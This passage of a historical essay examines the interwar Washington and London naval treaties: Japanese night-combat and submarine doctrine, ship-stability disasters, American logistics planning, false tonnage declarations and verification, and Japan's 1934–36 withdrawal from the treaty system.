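According to *Advanced Japanese Destroyers*, only the British navy put an emphasis on night combat similar to Japan's, after the German fleet escaped from it in the dark at Jutland in 1916. Britain's battle fleet was as large as any other, so a navy could have reasons besides an unfavourable treaty ratio to train for night battles. Japan had already used torpedoes at night in its war with Russia. The ratio made night fighting more important to Japan because its battleships were unlikely to win without an earlier success.

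The training proved its value in the Solomon Islands, in small battles over supply routes rather than as a prelude to a major fleet battle. At Tassafaronga, on 30 November 1942, eight Japanese destroyers met five American cruisers and several destroyers. The Americans detected the Japanese first, by radar, but the Japanese sank one cruiser and badly damaged three others with torpedoes, losing one destroyer. By late 1943, American crews had learned to use radar and torpedoes together and were winning night battles themselves.

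### Long-range submarines and bombers

The Washington treaty did not limit submarines. During the 1920s, Japan developed large boats that could cross the Pacific, watch American harbours and follow the fleet when it left. The London treaty capped submarine tonnage in 1930.

The plan required submarines to attack the same fleet repeatedly, so they had to overtake it on the surface after each attack. At 18 knots, a submarine 20 miles behind a fleet moving at 15 knots would need more than 13 hours to get 20 miles ahead of it. At 23 knots, it would need five. The J3 type, from the late 1930s, could reach about 23 knots.

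Weapons and Warfare reports that the naval staff firmly believed in the plan by 1930, but that the navy didn't rigorously practise its parts until these faster boats arrived. This is surprising, given how thoroughly the navy tested other tactics. Japan had 65 submarines when the Pacific war began in December 1941, according to the Hoover Institution. In 1942, Japanese submarines sank the carrier *Wasp* and finished off the damaged *Yorktown*. But they never wore down an American fleet on its way to a decisive battle, as the planners had intended.

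The land-based bomber was a newer idea. Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who had been on the Japanese delegation to London in 1930, became head of the technical division of the navy's aviation department later that year. He supported developing an aircraft that could carry a torpedo far out to sea from an island airfield, which, unlike a carrier, did not use up treaty tonnage.

The result was the Mitsubishi G3M, a twin-engined bomber that first flew in July 1935 and entered service the next year. It could carry an 800-kilogram torpedo or a similar weight of bombs, and had a maximum range of more than 2,300 nautical miles. In August 1937, G3Ms flew from Formosa and Kyushu to bomb cities in China. Designers had kept them light by leaving out armour and protected fuel tanks, which helps explain why they suffered heavy losses when they attacked without fighter escorts.

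On 10 December 1941, about 85 G3M and newer G4M bombers from bases near Saigon attacked the British battleship *Prince of Wales* and battle cruiser *Repulse* off Malaya. They sank both ships and lost three aircraft. *Repulse* was on the 1922 list of ships Britain could keep, and Britain laid down *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the day after the limits expired. The British ships had no fighter cover, so the attack is better evidence of the bombers' range and striking power than of how they would have done against a fleet with carriers.

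### *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Japan also tried to fit more weapons into each ship. The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so the navy could build small torpedo boats without using its destroyer allowance. *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database of engineering accidents, reports that the navy wanted a class of 1,000-ton destroyers in 1931 but did not have the tonnage, so it ordered the *Chidori* class of torpedo boats instead. The navy specified a speed of 30 knots and about the armament of a small destroyer, with three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes.

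The designers used light alloys and welding to keep the weight down to a planned 527 tons, but the guns and their turrets sat high on a small hull. When a ship leans, its buoyancy acts further towards the low side and pushes it upright. If its centre of gravity is too high, this force has less leverage, and beyond a certain angle the ship rolls over.

After launching *Chidori* in April 1933, the builders found that she weighed 30 tons more than planned and that her centre of gravity was 30 centimetres too high. On trials that autumn she rolled more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots. The navy stopped the tests, added bulges to the hull and accepted her after she passed a second set of tests.

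*Tomozuru*, the third of the class, entered service on 24 February 1934. In the early hours of 12 March she was returning to Sasebo from a night exercise in heavy seas. Waves came from behind and to one side, at almost the same rhythm as her natural roll, so each one made the roll worse. She had a full load of torpedoes but had used much of the fuel and water that would have kept her centre of gravity low. She capsized soon after four. Searchers found her upside down that afternoon and towed her to port. Of her crew, 100 died and 16 survived.

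An inquiry blamed the capsizing of the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* on her lack of stability, and the Japanese navy checked the rest of its ships. In 1934 and 1935 it removed weapons, lowered superstructures and added ballast across the fleet. The *Chidori* class, to which *Tomozuru* belonged, got lighter guns and lost half its torpedo tubes. The accident also led to changes to the carriers *Ryūjō* and *Sōryū*.

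A second disaster followed on 26 September 1935, when the temporary Fourth Fleet ran into a typhoon during exercises about 250 miles off northern Honshu. The bows of two large destroyers, *Hatsuyuki* and *Yūgiri*, broke off, and every ship in the storm suffered some damage. Two days later, the Auckland Star's *Fierce Typhoon* (1935) reported one sailor dead and 54 swept overboard and presumed drowned. It blamed a collision between four destroyers and a carrier, but the later engineering study attributes the damage to the waves.

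Naval architects at the time usually tested a hull's strength against an imaginary wave as long as the ship and one-twentieth as high. For a destroyer about 115 metres long, this meant a wave less than 6 metres high. Kobayashi's *The 4th Fleet incident* reports that the cruiser *Nachi* recorded waves 100 to 150 metres long and 10 to 15 metres high. Doubling the height of the test wave increased the calculated stress on the destroyers by 45 per cent in the middle of the hull and 69 per cent near the bow, where designers had used thinner structure to save weight.

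The navy had received a warning in July 1935, when the destroyer *Murakumo*, of the same type, came back from rough seas with wrinkled deck plates. The investigating officer thought her hull was seriously weak and advised reconsidering whether the type should take part in the exercises. His superior rejected the advice because he feared embarrassment just before the exercises began. The navy strengthened only *Murakumo*.

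After the storm, the navy strengthened the hulls of most of its smaller ships and went back to rivets for the most important joints, because shipbuilders did not yet understand welding well enough. Kobayashi reports that workers finished most of these changes by the end of 1936 and the rest by the end of 1938. The rebuilt destroyers weighed about 2,000 tons, several hundred more than before, and their top speed fell from 38 knots to about 34.

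Kobayashi partly blames the treaties, which encouraged Japan to get the greatest fighting power from a limited weight of ships. This fits *Tomozuru* well, because the 600-ton exemption was the reason for her size. It fits the two broken destroyers less well, because the navy designed them in the 1920s, when no treaty limited destroyers' total tonnage and each could weigh up to 10,000 tons. Japan's inferiority in battleships was a reason to want powerful destroyers, but cost and its designers' ambition kept them light.

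Other navies had stability problems too. In December 1944 a typhoon near the Philippines capsized three American destroyers that were low on fuel, and more than 700 men died. Two of them, *Hull* and *Monaghan*, belonged to the first American destroyer class built after the London treaty, although wartime equipment had since made them heavier.

### An American fleet without western bases

Manila is about 4,800 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor. War Plan Orange, the American plan for a war with Japan, required the fleet to cross that distance and then fight, but Article XIX of the Washington treaty prohibited the United States from building new docks or repair yards in Guam or the Philippines. John Kuehn, a historian of the Navy's General Board, argues that this clause influenced the design of the fleet more than the limits on ships did. Since the board could not count on bases, it looked for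 ships that could travel far and equipment to support them at sea.

In his interview with the U.S. Naval Institute, Kuehn credits the clause with a "blueprint" for a fleet that hardly depended on land bases, but not with most of the ships and equipment. Some of that fleet existed before the war, but much of it was still only planned.

The American navy made the most progress with engines. A steam engine gets more work from each ton of oil if the steam is hotter and at higher pressure. American warships of the early 1920s typically used steam at no more than 300 pounds per square inch. The destroyers that entered service from 1934 used about 400, and the newest battleships and destroyers of 1941 used about 600, at about 850 degrees Fahrenheit. The American battleship *Washington* used noticeably less fuel at cruising speed than the British *King George V* when the two served together in 1942.

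Refuelling at sea began before the treaties. In 1917 the oiler *Maumee*, with Chester Nimitz aboard as an engineer, refuelled American destroyers crossing the Atlantic. The ships steamed side by side and passed a hose between them. The US Navy kept practising this with destroyers, but large ships were harder to refuel because they needed more oil and the water between two big hulls tends to pull them together. In 1939 Nimitz, now a rear admiral, led trials in which large ships, including *Saratoga*, refuelled under way. The first of a new class of 18-knot oilers entered service the same year, built with government subsidies as commercial tankers that the navy could take over. Japan also learned to refuel large ships at sea, and its carriers did so on the way to Pearl Harbor, so navies had reasons to develop the technique apart from Article XIX.

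The General Board was particularly keen on floating dry docks. A floating dock sinks low enough for a damaged ship to enter, then pumps out its tanks and lifts the ship clear of the water. The treaty forbade new repair facilities in the Philippines, but not a dock that the fleet could tow there in wartime. The navy completed one such dock in the mid-1930s that could lift about 2,200 tons, enough for a destroyer. Docks that could lift a battleship at an advanced base remained designs until the war. Workers assembled the first of these from ten sections in the South Pacific, where it went into use in 1943 and 1944.

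The US Navy's General Board wanted submarines that could reach Japanese waters from Hawaii and stay there, and in the 1920s the navy built some of more than 2,700 tons. The London treaty limited its submarine fleet to 52,700 tons, enough for only 19 boats of that size but about 40 of 1,300 tons. The navy moved to medium-sized boats and worked with manufacturers on compact diesel engines that railways could also use. By 1941 its newest submarines could travel about 11,000 nautical miles and patrol for up to 75 days. The navy had designed them mainly to scout for the fleet and attack warships, but after it fixed serious faults in their torpedoes, they did the most damage to Japanese merchant shipping.

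| | In service by December 1941 | Mostly planned, or built during the war |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | High-pressure steam in new destroyers and battleships | Wider use across the wartime fleet |
| Refuelling at sea | Tested methods and a few fast oilers | Enough oilers to supply large carrier forces for weeks |
| Floating docks | One small mobile dock, and larger docks at fixed bases | Sectional docks for battleships and carriers |
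| Submarines | Nearly 40 long-range boats completed since 1935 | Most of the *Gato* class and its successors |
| Mobile repair bases | A few repair ships and tenders | Large service squadrons in Pacific lagoons |

Pearlman (2010), reviewing Kuehn's book in the *Naval War College Review*, says the ban on bases led to floating docks, better transport and ships with a much greater operating radius. But the Americans might have needed these anyway, because Congress was unwilling to pay for bases, as Hughes had expected. After the ban expired, a board of naval officers recommended developing Guam, and in February 1939 the House of Representatives refused to fund even modest harbour work there. The ban probably mattered most to planning. The U.S. Naval Institute's summary of the book says that the General Board felt especially constrained by it. For fifteen years, it gave the board a firm legal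 reason not to plan around bases that Congress might one day approve.

### Rebuilding the old battleships

The battleship holiday made old ships worth improving, and navies used the 3,000 tons of extra protection that the Washington treaty allowed each ship. Kuehn counts the American modernisation programme among his main examples of innovation under the treaty.

The US Navy modernised its older battleships between the mid-1920s and 1934. It added torpedo bulges and thicker decks, and replaced coal-fired boilers with oil-fired ones on the six oldest ships. Oil contains more energy per ton than coal, and crews can pump it aboard at sea. The new boilers were also lighter, which freed some weight for other improvements. On several ships the navy raised the maximum elevation of the main guns from 15 to 30 degrees, which increased the range of a 14-inch gun from less than 12 nautical miles to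 about 17. Britain objected that the treaty did not allow this.

American refits added little speed, and the old battleships could still make only about 21 knots, far too slow to accompany *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Italy and Japan made their old ships much faster in the 1930s. Italy rebuilt two battleships from the First World War with longer hulls and new engines, raising their speed from about 21 knots to 27 or 28. It also bored out their 12-inch guns to 12.6 inches under an exception in the treaty. Japan gave its four *Kongō*-class ships new engines that raised their speed to about 30 knots, so that they could lead the planned night attack.

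Britain had less money for such work, but between 1934 and 1937 it thoroughly rebuilt *Warspite*, which had entered service in 1915. New machinery saved about 1,500 tons, and higher elevation extended her guns' range. In July 1940, off Calabria, she hit *Giulio Cesare*, a rebuilt Italian battleship that had entered service in 1914, from about 13 nautical miles. It was one of the longest-range hits ever scored by one moving battleship on another.

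The extra protection was less successful against the aircraft of 1941. *Arizona* had received thicker decks and bulges between 1929 and 1931. At Pearl Harbor, a bomb of about 1,760 pounds that the Japanese had made from a 16-inch battleship shell went through the decks and set off the forward magazines, killing 1,177 men. *Oklahoma*, which also had bulges, capsized after several torpedo hits. Both ships were moored and unprepared, which made the attack an unusually severe test, but the aircraft also carried much heavier weapons than those in service when the delegates set the 3,000-ton allowance.

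## How much did the signatories cheat, and could the others tell?

Italy and Japan built cruisers well above the 10,000-ton limit but reported that the ships complied. The United States completed two carriers that were each 3,000 tons over the limit. Britain left part of a battleship's protection out of the ship's official weight, and France began more battleships than the treaty allowed. The other powers suspected much of this at the time, but had no right to inspect foreign ships and seldom complained.

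### What counted as cheating

Writers on the treaties often use "cheating" to describe four quite different things. In a false declaration, a government reports a ship's weight that it knows is wrong. A government uses a loophole when it defeats a treaty's purpose without clearly breaking its terms. Weight growth happens when a ship turns out heavier than her designers intended. In an open breach, a government exceeds a limit and does not hide it.

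Some weight growth was normal, because designers had to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before anyone made them. The Japanese torpedo boat *Chidori* came out nearly 6 per cent above her planned weight but still under her treaty limit, so nobody had a reason to make her overweight on purpose. An excess of a few per cent is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. But once a navy knew that a finished ship was over the limit, it had to either report her real weight or make a false declaration by repeating the planned one, even if the growth was accidental.

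The table uses standard displacement. The actual weights are approximate, and published estimates for *Akagi* differ more than most.

| Ships | Declared, tons each | Actual, tons each | Excess | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* (US) | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | Loophole |
| *Nelson*, *Rodney* (Britain) | 33,500 | 33,500 | None | Loophole |
| *Akagi* (Japan) | 26,900 | 29,500 | 10% | Probably false declaration |
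| *Myōkō* class, 4 ships (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,000 | 10% | Weight growth, then false declaration |
| *Mogami* class, 4 ships (Japan) | 8,500 | 11,000 | 29% | False declaration and weight growth |
| *Trento* class, 2 ships (Italy) | 10,000 | 10,350 | 3–4% | Weight growth |
| *Zara* class, 4 ships (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,300–11,700 | 13–17% | False declaration |
| *Littorio*, *Vittorio Veneto* (Italy) | 35,000 | 40,100 | 15% | False declaration |

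France is not in the table because it broke the treaty by starting too many battleships, and it did not need to lie about their size.

### The American reading of the 3,000-ton allowance

The carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were going to weigh nearly 36,000 tons each, but Article IX of the Washington treaty allowed only 33,000. To cover the excess, the US Navy used the treaty's allowance for rebuilding old ships, which permitted 3,000 tons of extra protection for each "retained" capital ship or carrier.

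This argument had some merit. The hulls predated the treaty, converting a battle cruiser into a carrier was a reconstruction in the ordinary sense of the word, and the ships did have elaborate protection against torpedoes.

The case against the American reading was stronger. The rule allowed an "increase of displacement" in "existing tonnage", which implies a finished ship with a known weight. The delegates were apparently thinking of refits some years into a ship's life. They had also written Article IX specifically for conversions like these, and it set a maximum of 33,000 tons. If the American reading were right, the real maximum would have been 36,000, and it is hard to see why the delegates would have written down the smaller figure.

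No other government challenged the Americans, who went on listing both ships at 33,000 tons. Their reading of the treaty also let the navy leave the extra 6,000 tons out of its carrier total, which made room for *Wasp*. If the navy had counted them, it would have had 63,000 tons for all its other carriers. *Ranger*, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* took up about 54,100 of that, so only about 8,900 tons would have remained for the 14,700-ton *Wasp* when work on her began in 1936.

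### The water in *Nelson*'s sides

When a torpedo explodes against a ship, the blast drives pieces of the hull inwards. A layer of liquid behind the outer plating slows these fragments and spreads the shock over a larger area of the inner wall. But liquid is heavy. A layer of fresh water 4 feet thick, 20 feet deep and 300 feet long on each side of a ship would weigh about 1,300 tons in total, almost 4 per cent of the 35,000 tons the treaty allowed a battleship.

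Standard displacement excluded reserve boiler water. The British designers of *Nelson* and *Rodney* therefore arranged the side compartments so that the boilers could use the water in them, and none of it counted. American designers got much the same benefit by storing fuel oil, which also did not count, in layers along the sides of their battleships.

This was a milder case than the American carriers. The definition plainly left out boiler water, and all five governments had agreed to it. The British also made little use of the weight they saved, because they had been so anxious to economise elsewhere that *Nelson* and *Rodney* came out about 1,500 tons below the 35,000-ton limit. If the real water layer weighed about as much as the one in the example, the ships would have met the limit even with the water included.

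### Italy's *Zara* class

Italy's first treaty cruisers, the *Trento* class, were very fast and thinly armoured. While they were still under construction, some Italian admirals began to doubt their value and asked for a better-protected ship with a side armour belt 200 millimetres (7.9 inches) thick, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of at least 32 knots. The designers soon found that no 10,000-ton ship could have all three.

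The Italian naval command told its designers to exceed the 10,000-ton limit but to save as much weight as they could. The designers cut the armour belt to 150 millimetres, left out the torpedo tubes and used two propellers instead of four. When they finished the design in 1928, it was still at least 1,300 tons too heavy. Italy then built four of these ships and presented them as 10,000-ton cruisers.

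The Italian navy knew before it laid the first *Zara* keel in 1929 that the ships would break the limit, so its declaration was knowingly false. The earlier *Trento* class was only a few hundred tons overweight, which could easily have been an accident. The *Zara* ships had about three times the protection of the *Trento* class and were among the best-armoured cruisers in the world.

Italy also declared the battleships *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto*, which it began in 1934, at exactly 35,000 tons, but *Littorio* exceeded that figure by about 5,000 tons. In a note to its building timetable in the 1922 treaty, reproduced by ibiblio, Italy had reserved the right to use its battleship tonnage as it thought best, "subject solely" to its total tonnage and the limit of 35,000 tons a ship.

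### Japan's cruisers

The Japanese excess built up more gradually. The designers of *Myōkō* aimed at 10,000 tons, but the ship came out nearly 1,000 tons over. The navy kept 10,000 as the official figure and did the same with later ships. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, wrote in 1991 that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons.

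*Mogami* exceeded her declared tonnage partly through deception and partly through growth beyond her design. Japan declared her at 8,500 tons but designed her for 9,500. Most of the remaining excess was growth, including the bulges that the navy added after finding her unstable.

*Mogami* was about 10 per cent over the 10,000 tons that the treaty allowed a cruiser, and *Zara* was further over. Naval Gazing calls the *Mogami* class probably the worst violator of the tonnage limit, which is true if one compares the ships with their declared weight instead.

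Japan claimed a weight of only 8,500 tons for cruisers that could legally weigh 10,000 because the London treaty also capped the total tonnage of light cruisers. Japan planned six large ones, the four *Mogamis* and the pair that became *Tone* and *Chikuma*. At about 8,500 tons each, they would use up 51,000 tons, which would have covered only four ships of 11,000 tons. Understating a ship's weight could therefore give a navy more ships under a total limit, in addition to the better ship it gave under a unit limit.

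### France's extra battleships

France could begin 70,000 tons of new battleships before the limits expired. It used 53,000 on *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg*, two fairly small battleships of 26,500 tons each, which left 17,000. In October 1935 it laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu*, which put it 18,000 tons over its allowance. It began *Jean Bart*, of the same size, in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty lapsed. That raised the excess to 53,000 tons, or 76 per cent of the allowance.

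When Britain objected, France replied that Britain had no standing to complain, because in June 1935 it had signed a naval agreement with Germany that set aside the naval limits in the Treaty of Versailles. According to Legion Magazine's *Weasel words, workarounds and loopholes*, the British negotiated the agreement without consulting their key allies.

The French answer was legally weak, because Britain's treatment of the Versailles treaty did not release France from the Washington treaty, to which the United States and Japan were also parties. The strategic argument was much stronger. The Anglo-German agreement let Germany build up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. For capital ships, 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons was 183,750, slightly more than the 175,000 the Washington treaty allowed France. France had accepted that limit when Germany was disarmed, and Italy was now also building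 two new battleships.

If France had waited until January 1937 to start building *Richelieu*, the ship would have been about fourteen months further from completion in June 1940, when it escaped from Brest just ahead of the German army.

### How the powers watched one another

The Washington treaty required governments to give notice only of new capital ships and carriers, and the London treaty extended this to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Within a month of laying a keel, a government had to report the date, the ship's type and standard displacement, her length, beam and draught (how deep she sat in the water), and the calibre of her largest gun. It had to report again when the ship was complete.

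Governments checked these notices against whatever else they could find. Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, went to launches, toured the ships their hosts chose to show them and read the local press. Parliaments voted money for new ships, so published budgets showed how many a navy was building and roughly what they cost. The League of Nations printed naval strengths in an annual *Armaments Year-Book*, and photographs showed how many guns a ship carried.

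These methods worked well for keels, hulls and turrets, but weight was far harder to check. A yard could hardly hide a battleship for the years it took to build, and the three largest navies kept the battleship holiday.

An observer on the quay who did not know how full a cruiser's tanks were could not tell an overweight ship from one within the limit that had just refuelled. A *Zara*-class cruiser was about 589 feet long and 68 feet wide at the waterline. If the hull filled 70 per cent of that rectangle, as is typical of such ships, it sank about an inch for every 66 tons put aboard. The illegal 1,500 tons would therefore make it float about 23 inches deeper, while taking on its full 2,400 tons of fuel would lower it by about three feet.

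Naval architects could also check whether a ship of the declared weight could carry what they saw on her. Britain was building the *Southampton*, the first of its Town-class cruisers, at 9,100 tons, with twelve 6-inch guns and 75,000 horsepower. Japan claimed that *Mogami* weighed 600 tons less, yet had fifteen guns, torpedoes, 152,000 horsepower and a speed of 37 knots. When naval intelligence gave these figures to the British navy's director of naval construction in 1935, he is said to have replied that the Japanese must be lying or building their ships out of cardboard.

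Both guesses were partly right. The declared weight was false, and the hull was also too lightly built, so its welds cracked when the ship fired her guns on trials. From the test, the British could tell that something was wrong, but not whether the figure was false, the ship was flimsy, or the engineering had really advanced. Japanese ships sometimes did contain real advances, and a few years later American experts wrongly refused to believe reports of one, the Type 93 torpedo.

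The best evidence came by accident, after a tank of aviation petrol exploded aboard the Italian *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* in August 1936. She had just left Tangier on her way home from a visit to Germany, and was so badly damaged that she put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Later histories report that British officials examined her in dry dock and concluded that she was well over 10,000 tons. A dry dock exposes the whole hull, so engineers can calculate from its shape how much water the ship displaces at any draught. If they also know what fuel is aboard, they can work out her standard displacement.

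Such chances were rare. Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, gives a minister's list of the foreign warships that British naval dockyards docked or repaired over five years. The list has none for 1933, one Colombian ship for 1934 and one Dutch submarine for 1935.

### Why so few governments protested

Britain made no formal complaint about *Gorizia*'s extra 1,700 tons. The treaty was due to expire within four months, and Britain was trying to repair its relations with Italy after opposing the invasion of Ethiopia. That these were the reasons is an inference from the timing, but it fits the way governments behaved in other cases.

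The treaties also offered no proportionate remedy for small violations. They set up no court and no penalties. A power that suspected another could complain, ask for a conference, build more ships itself where an escalator clause allowed it, or give notice and end the Washington treaty for everyone. Ending the treaty over some Japanese cruisers that were 10 per cent too heavy would have been far worse than the offence, because it would have freed Japan to build any number of cruisers of any size.

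A complaint could also invite one in return. The Americans could not easily complain to Japan about *Akagi* while *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed 36,000 tons. Britain did protest when the US Navy raised the guns of its old battleships, and again over the French battleships. In both cases the facts were public and the argument was about what the treaty allowed. Governments complained much less about hidden weight, where an accuser would have needed evidence and perhaps had to reveal how he got it.

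Inspections might have settled such doubts, but they would also have revealed military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, quoted in Legion Magazine, argue that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but not so much that the inspectors gain a military advantage. To verify *Zara*'s weight, a British inspector would have had to learn the thickness of her armour, the layout of her compartments and the size of her fuel tanks, details that would also have been valuable to British gunnery officers.

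### Did the cheating change the balance?

The hidden and disputed excess across all the ships in the table comes to about 39,000 tons. The Washington treaty allowed the five powers almost 2.2 million tons of capital ships and carriers, so the excess was less than 2 per cent of that allowance, and the share would be smaller still if the allowance included cruisers. Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the capital ships that the United States alone gave up at 771,000 tons, about twenty times the excess. France's open breach, at 53,000 tons, was also larger than the excess.

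| Navy and class | Excess, tons | Limit, tons | Excess as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, carriers | 6,000 | 135,000 | 4% |
| Japan, carriers (*Akagi* only) | 2,600 | 81,000 | 3% |
| Japan, light cruisers (*Mogami* class) | 10,000 | 100,450 | 10% |
| Italy, new battleships | 10,200 | 70,000 | 15% |
| France, new battleships | 53,000 | 70,000 | 76% |

Small excesses could still matter where the powers had bargained over a few percentage points. Under the London treaty, Japan would have about 68 per cent of American heavy cruiser tonnage in 1936, but its navy wanted 70. If all eight of its 10,000-ton cruisers were as overweight as *Myōkō*, the true figure was about 73 per cent, and Japan had secretly got, by weight, the ratio it had failed to get at the conference.

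The real gap was probably wider, because American designers erred in the other direction. They were so careful to stay under the limit that *Pensacola* came out at 9,100 tons. *Myōkō* was about a fifth heavier than that. The Americans could have used the remaining 900 tons for armour, which their early treaty cruisers badly needed.

Hoffman thinks the cheating did not affect the war. He attributes the early Japanese victories around Guadalcanal to better tactics, training and weapons, not to the size of the ships, and points out that the Americans won nearly all the later surface battles. Aircraft decided most of the other battles. The fate of the *Zara* class supports his view. At Cape Matapan in March 1941, three of the four ships met British battleships at close range in the dark, and their extra armour was no use against 15-inch guns.

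Hoffman's main conclusion holds, but two of his claims need correcting. He slightly overstates how separate weapons were from weight, since the US Navy had dropped its cruisers' torpedo tubes partly to save weight and Japan's heavier cruisers kept theirs. He also writes that understating the ships' weight did not increase the number Japan could have, which is wrong for the six large light cruisers. But Japan finished only two of them before the limits expired, and it could have built the others legally soon afterwards.

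Naval Gazing rejects the charge that cheating by others made the treaties fail or made them harmful to Britain and the United States. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), the naval historian John Jordan makes a strong case that the Washington treaty achieved its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well. The powers did scrap the ships they had promised to, and Britain, the United States and Japan went without new battleships for years.

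Legion Magazine is much harsher, calling the treaty "something of a farce" because every signatory ended up defying its spirit and none faced significant consequences. It is right about the consequences, but it treats *Nelson*'s boiler water and *Littorio*'s 5,000 undeclared tons as the same sort of offence, although the British ships met the limit as the treaty defined it and the Italian ones did not.

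A more serious criticism is that the treaties restrained the countries that took them seriously and left the others freer. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, makes a version of this argument that depends little on cheating. Britain and the United States often built less than the treaties allowed, but Japan did not show the same restraint. Costlow argues that Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next agreement might limit or scrap, and that British politicians hoped for further cuts, which made it awkward for the Admiralty to ask even for its full allowance.

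Unbuilt ships mattered more than overweight ones. At the end of 1936 the United States had completed 80,500 of the 135,000 tons of carriers it was allowed. The shortfall of 54,500 tons was about twenty times *Akagi*'s excess tonnage.

It is less clear that the treaties caused the shortfall. Hoffman notes that Congress had rejected President Wilson's 1919 building programme and cut the navy's personnel budget before the Washington conference met, and he concludes that the American and British fleets would have been no larger without the treaties. Costlow partly concedes the point, since his first lesson is that arms control mostly ratifies decisions governments have already made. The American record in the early 1920s fits Hoffman's account. The effects of the treaties and of congressional thrift are harder to separate by the 1930s, because a congressman who wanted to save money could cite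 the hope of another treaty as his reason.

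## How did navies prepare for the treaties to end?

Every naval staff knew from 1930 that the limits on battleships, carriers and cruisers might end after 31 December 1936. Arms control specialists use "breakout" to mean rapid building beyond a treaty's limits by a power that has left it. How well a navy does in a breakout depends on the designs it has prepared and on how much its shipyards, steelworks and gun factories can produce. Japan prepared the most designs, while the United States had by far the most industrial capacity.

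### Why Japan left

Japanese naval officers had disagreed about the treaties since 1922. The officers whom historians call the Treaty Faction were mostly administrators in the Navy Ministry. They thought Japan could not afford an arms race and that the existing ratio was adequate for now. The Fleet Faction, led by Katō Kanji, wanted at least 70 per cent of American strength. In *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) finds that opposition was strongest on the Naval General Staff, which drew up the war plans. He describes a "violent collision" between the two sides over the London treaty.

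Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi's cabinet settled Japan's demands in November 1929. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet wanted 70 per cent of the American total in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. Japan nearly got the combined figure. The 1930 treaty allowed it 367,050 tons across the three classes and the United States 526,200, a ratio of 69.75 per cent. That left Japan 1,290 tons short of 70 per cent, less than the weight of one large destroyer.

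But the treaty gave Japan only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers, and a third less submarine tonnage than it wanted. Its navy was counting on both types to wear down the American fleet before the main battle. In a memoir reproduced in Far Outliers' *Effects of Arms Control on Japan, 1930* (2016), the destroyer captain Tameichi Hara recalled that the terms put naval officers "in a frenzy", though he admitted that their anger was difficult to explain in hindsight.

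Japanese naval officers were also arguing about who had the right to decide the size of the fleet. Japan's constitution made the emperor supreme commander. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, claimed that the government could not accept a fleet size his staff had rejected. Prime Minister Hamaguchi accepted it anyway, and Katō resigned in June 1930. That November a nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station, and he died the following year. In May 1932 a group of young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. The navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, then forced leading members of the Treaty Faction into retirement in 1933 and 1934.

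When Britain, the United States and Japan began talks in London in October 1934, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", the same maximum for all three navies. It also wanted to abolish or sharply reduce the ships it considered offensive, including battleships and carriers. Its ambassador in Washington, Saito Hirosi, said that Japan would discard half its navy if the others agreed, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*. Britain and the United States refused. Both had to keep ships in more than one ocean, so equal totals would have left Japan much stronger in the western Pacific.

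Ambassador Saito delivered Japan's notice to end the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934. In his accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he explained that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly but none would, and that it had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Senior officers in Tokyo had already sent the news by wireless to every squadron and base, amid what the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) called great rejoicing. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), the American secretary of state expressed "genuine regret" but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

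Japan attended the second London conference, repeated its demand for equality, and walked out on 15 January 1936.

Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan’s 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, calls the withdrawal risky and asks why the government went along with the navy. Part of the reason is that the murders and forced retirements had removed or frightened many of the people who might have objected.

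The Japanese navy also had a reasonable argument about timing. At the end of 1936 the United States had 80,500 tons of carriers. Japan had about 68,400 tons on its declared figures, counting the old *Hōshō*, or 85 per cent of the American total. Once the Americans finished *Yorktown*, *Enterprise* and *Wasp*, a Japan that stayed within its limit would fall to 60 per cent. The ratio had put Japan at little disadvantage while Congress was unwilling to pay for ships, but the disadvantage would grow as the United States built up to its own limit.

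This argument was weak because the treaty also limited the Americans. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who signed it for Japan and died in 1923, had thought it a "foregone conclusion" that Japan would lose an open race. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) describes how his successors abandoned this view and came to believe that American wealth would not matter if American politicians lacked the will to build. They had evidence for this in the 1920s, but nine months before Saito gave notice, Congress voted to bring the fleet up to its treaty limits.

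Biographers credit Yamamoto Isoroku with seeing the danger of a naval race with America. He reportedly said that the ratio suited Japan because it restricted the other parties, and that nobody who had seen the car factories of Detroit and the oilfields of Texas would want such a race. But he did not consistently defend the treaties. He had opposed the terms in 1930, and he presented Japan's demand for equality in 1934. The National Interest quotes him looking forward to a day when Britain and the United States would be "kowtowing to us". He wanted Japan to compete in aircraft, where it might keep up, rather than in battleships.

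Money was the other restraint on Japan's navy. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister, told a newspaper that he would keep resisting larger naval budgets even if no treaty bound Japan. Rebel soldiers killed him in his bed on 26 February 1936, six weeks after Japan walked out of the London naval conference.

### Ships designed for quick conversion

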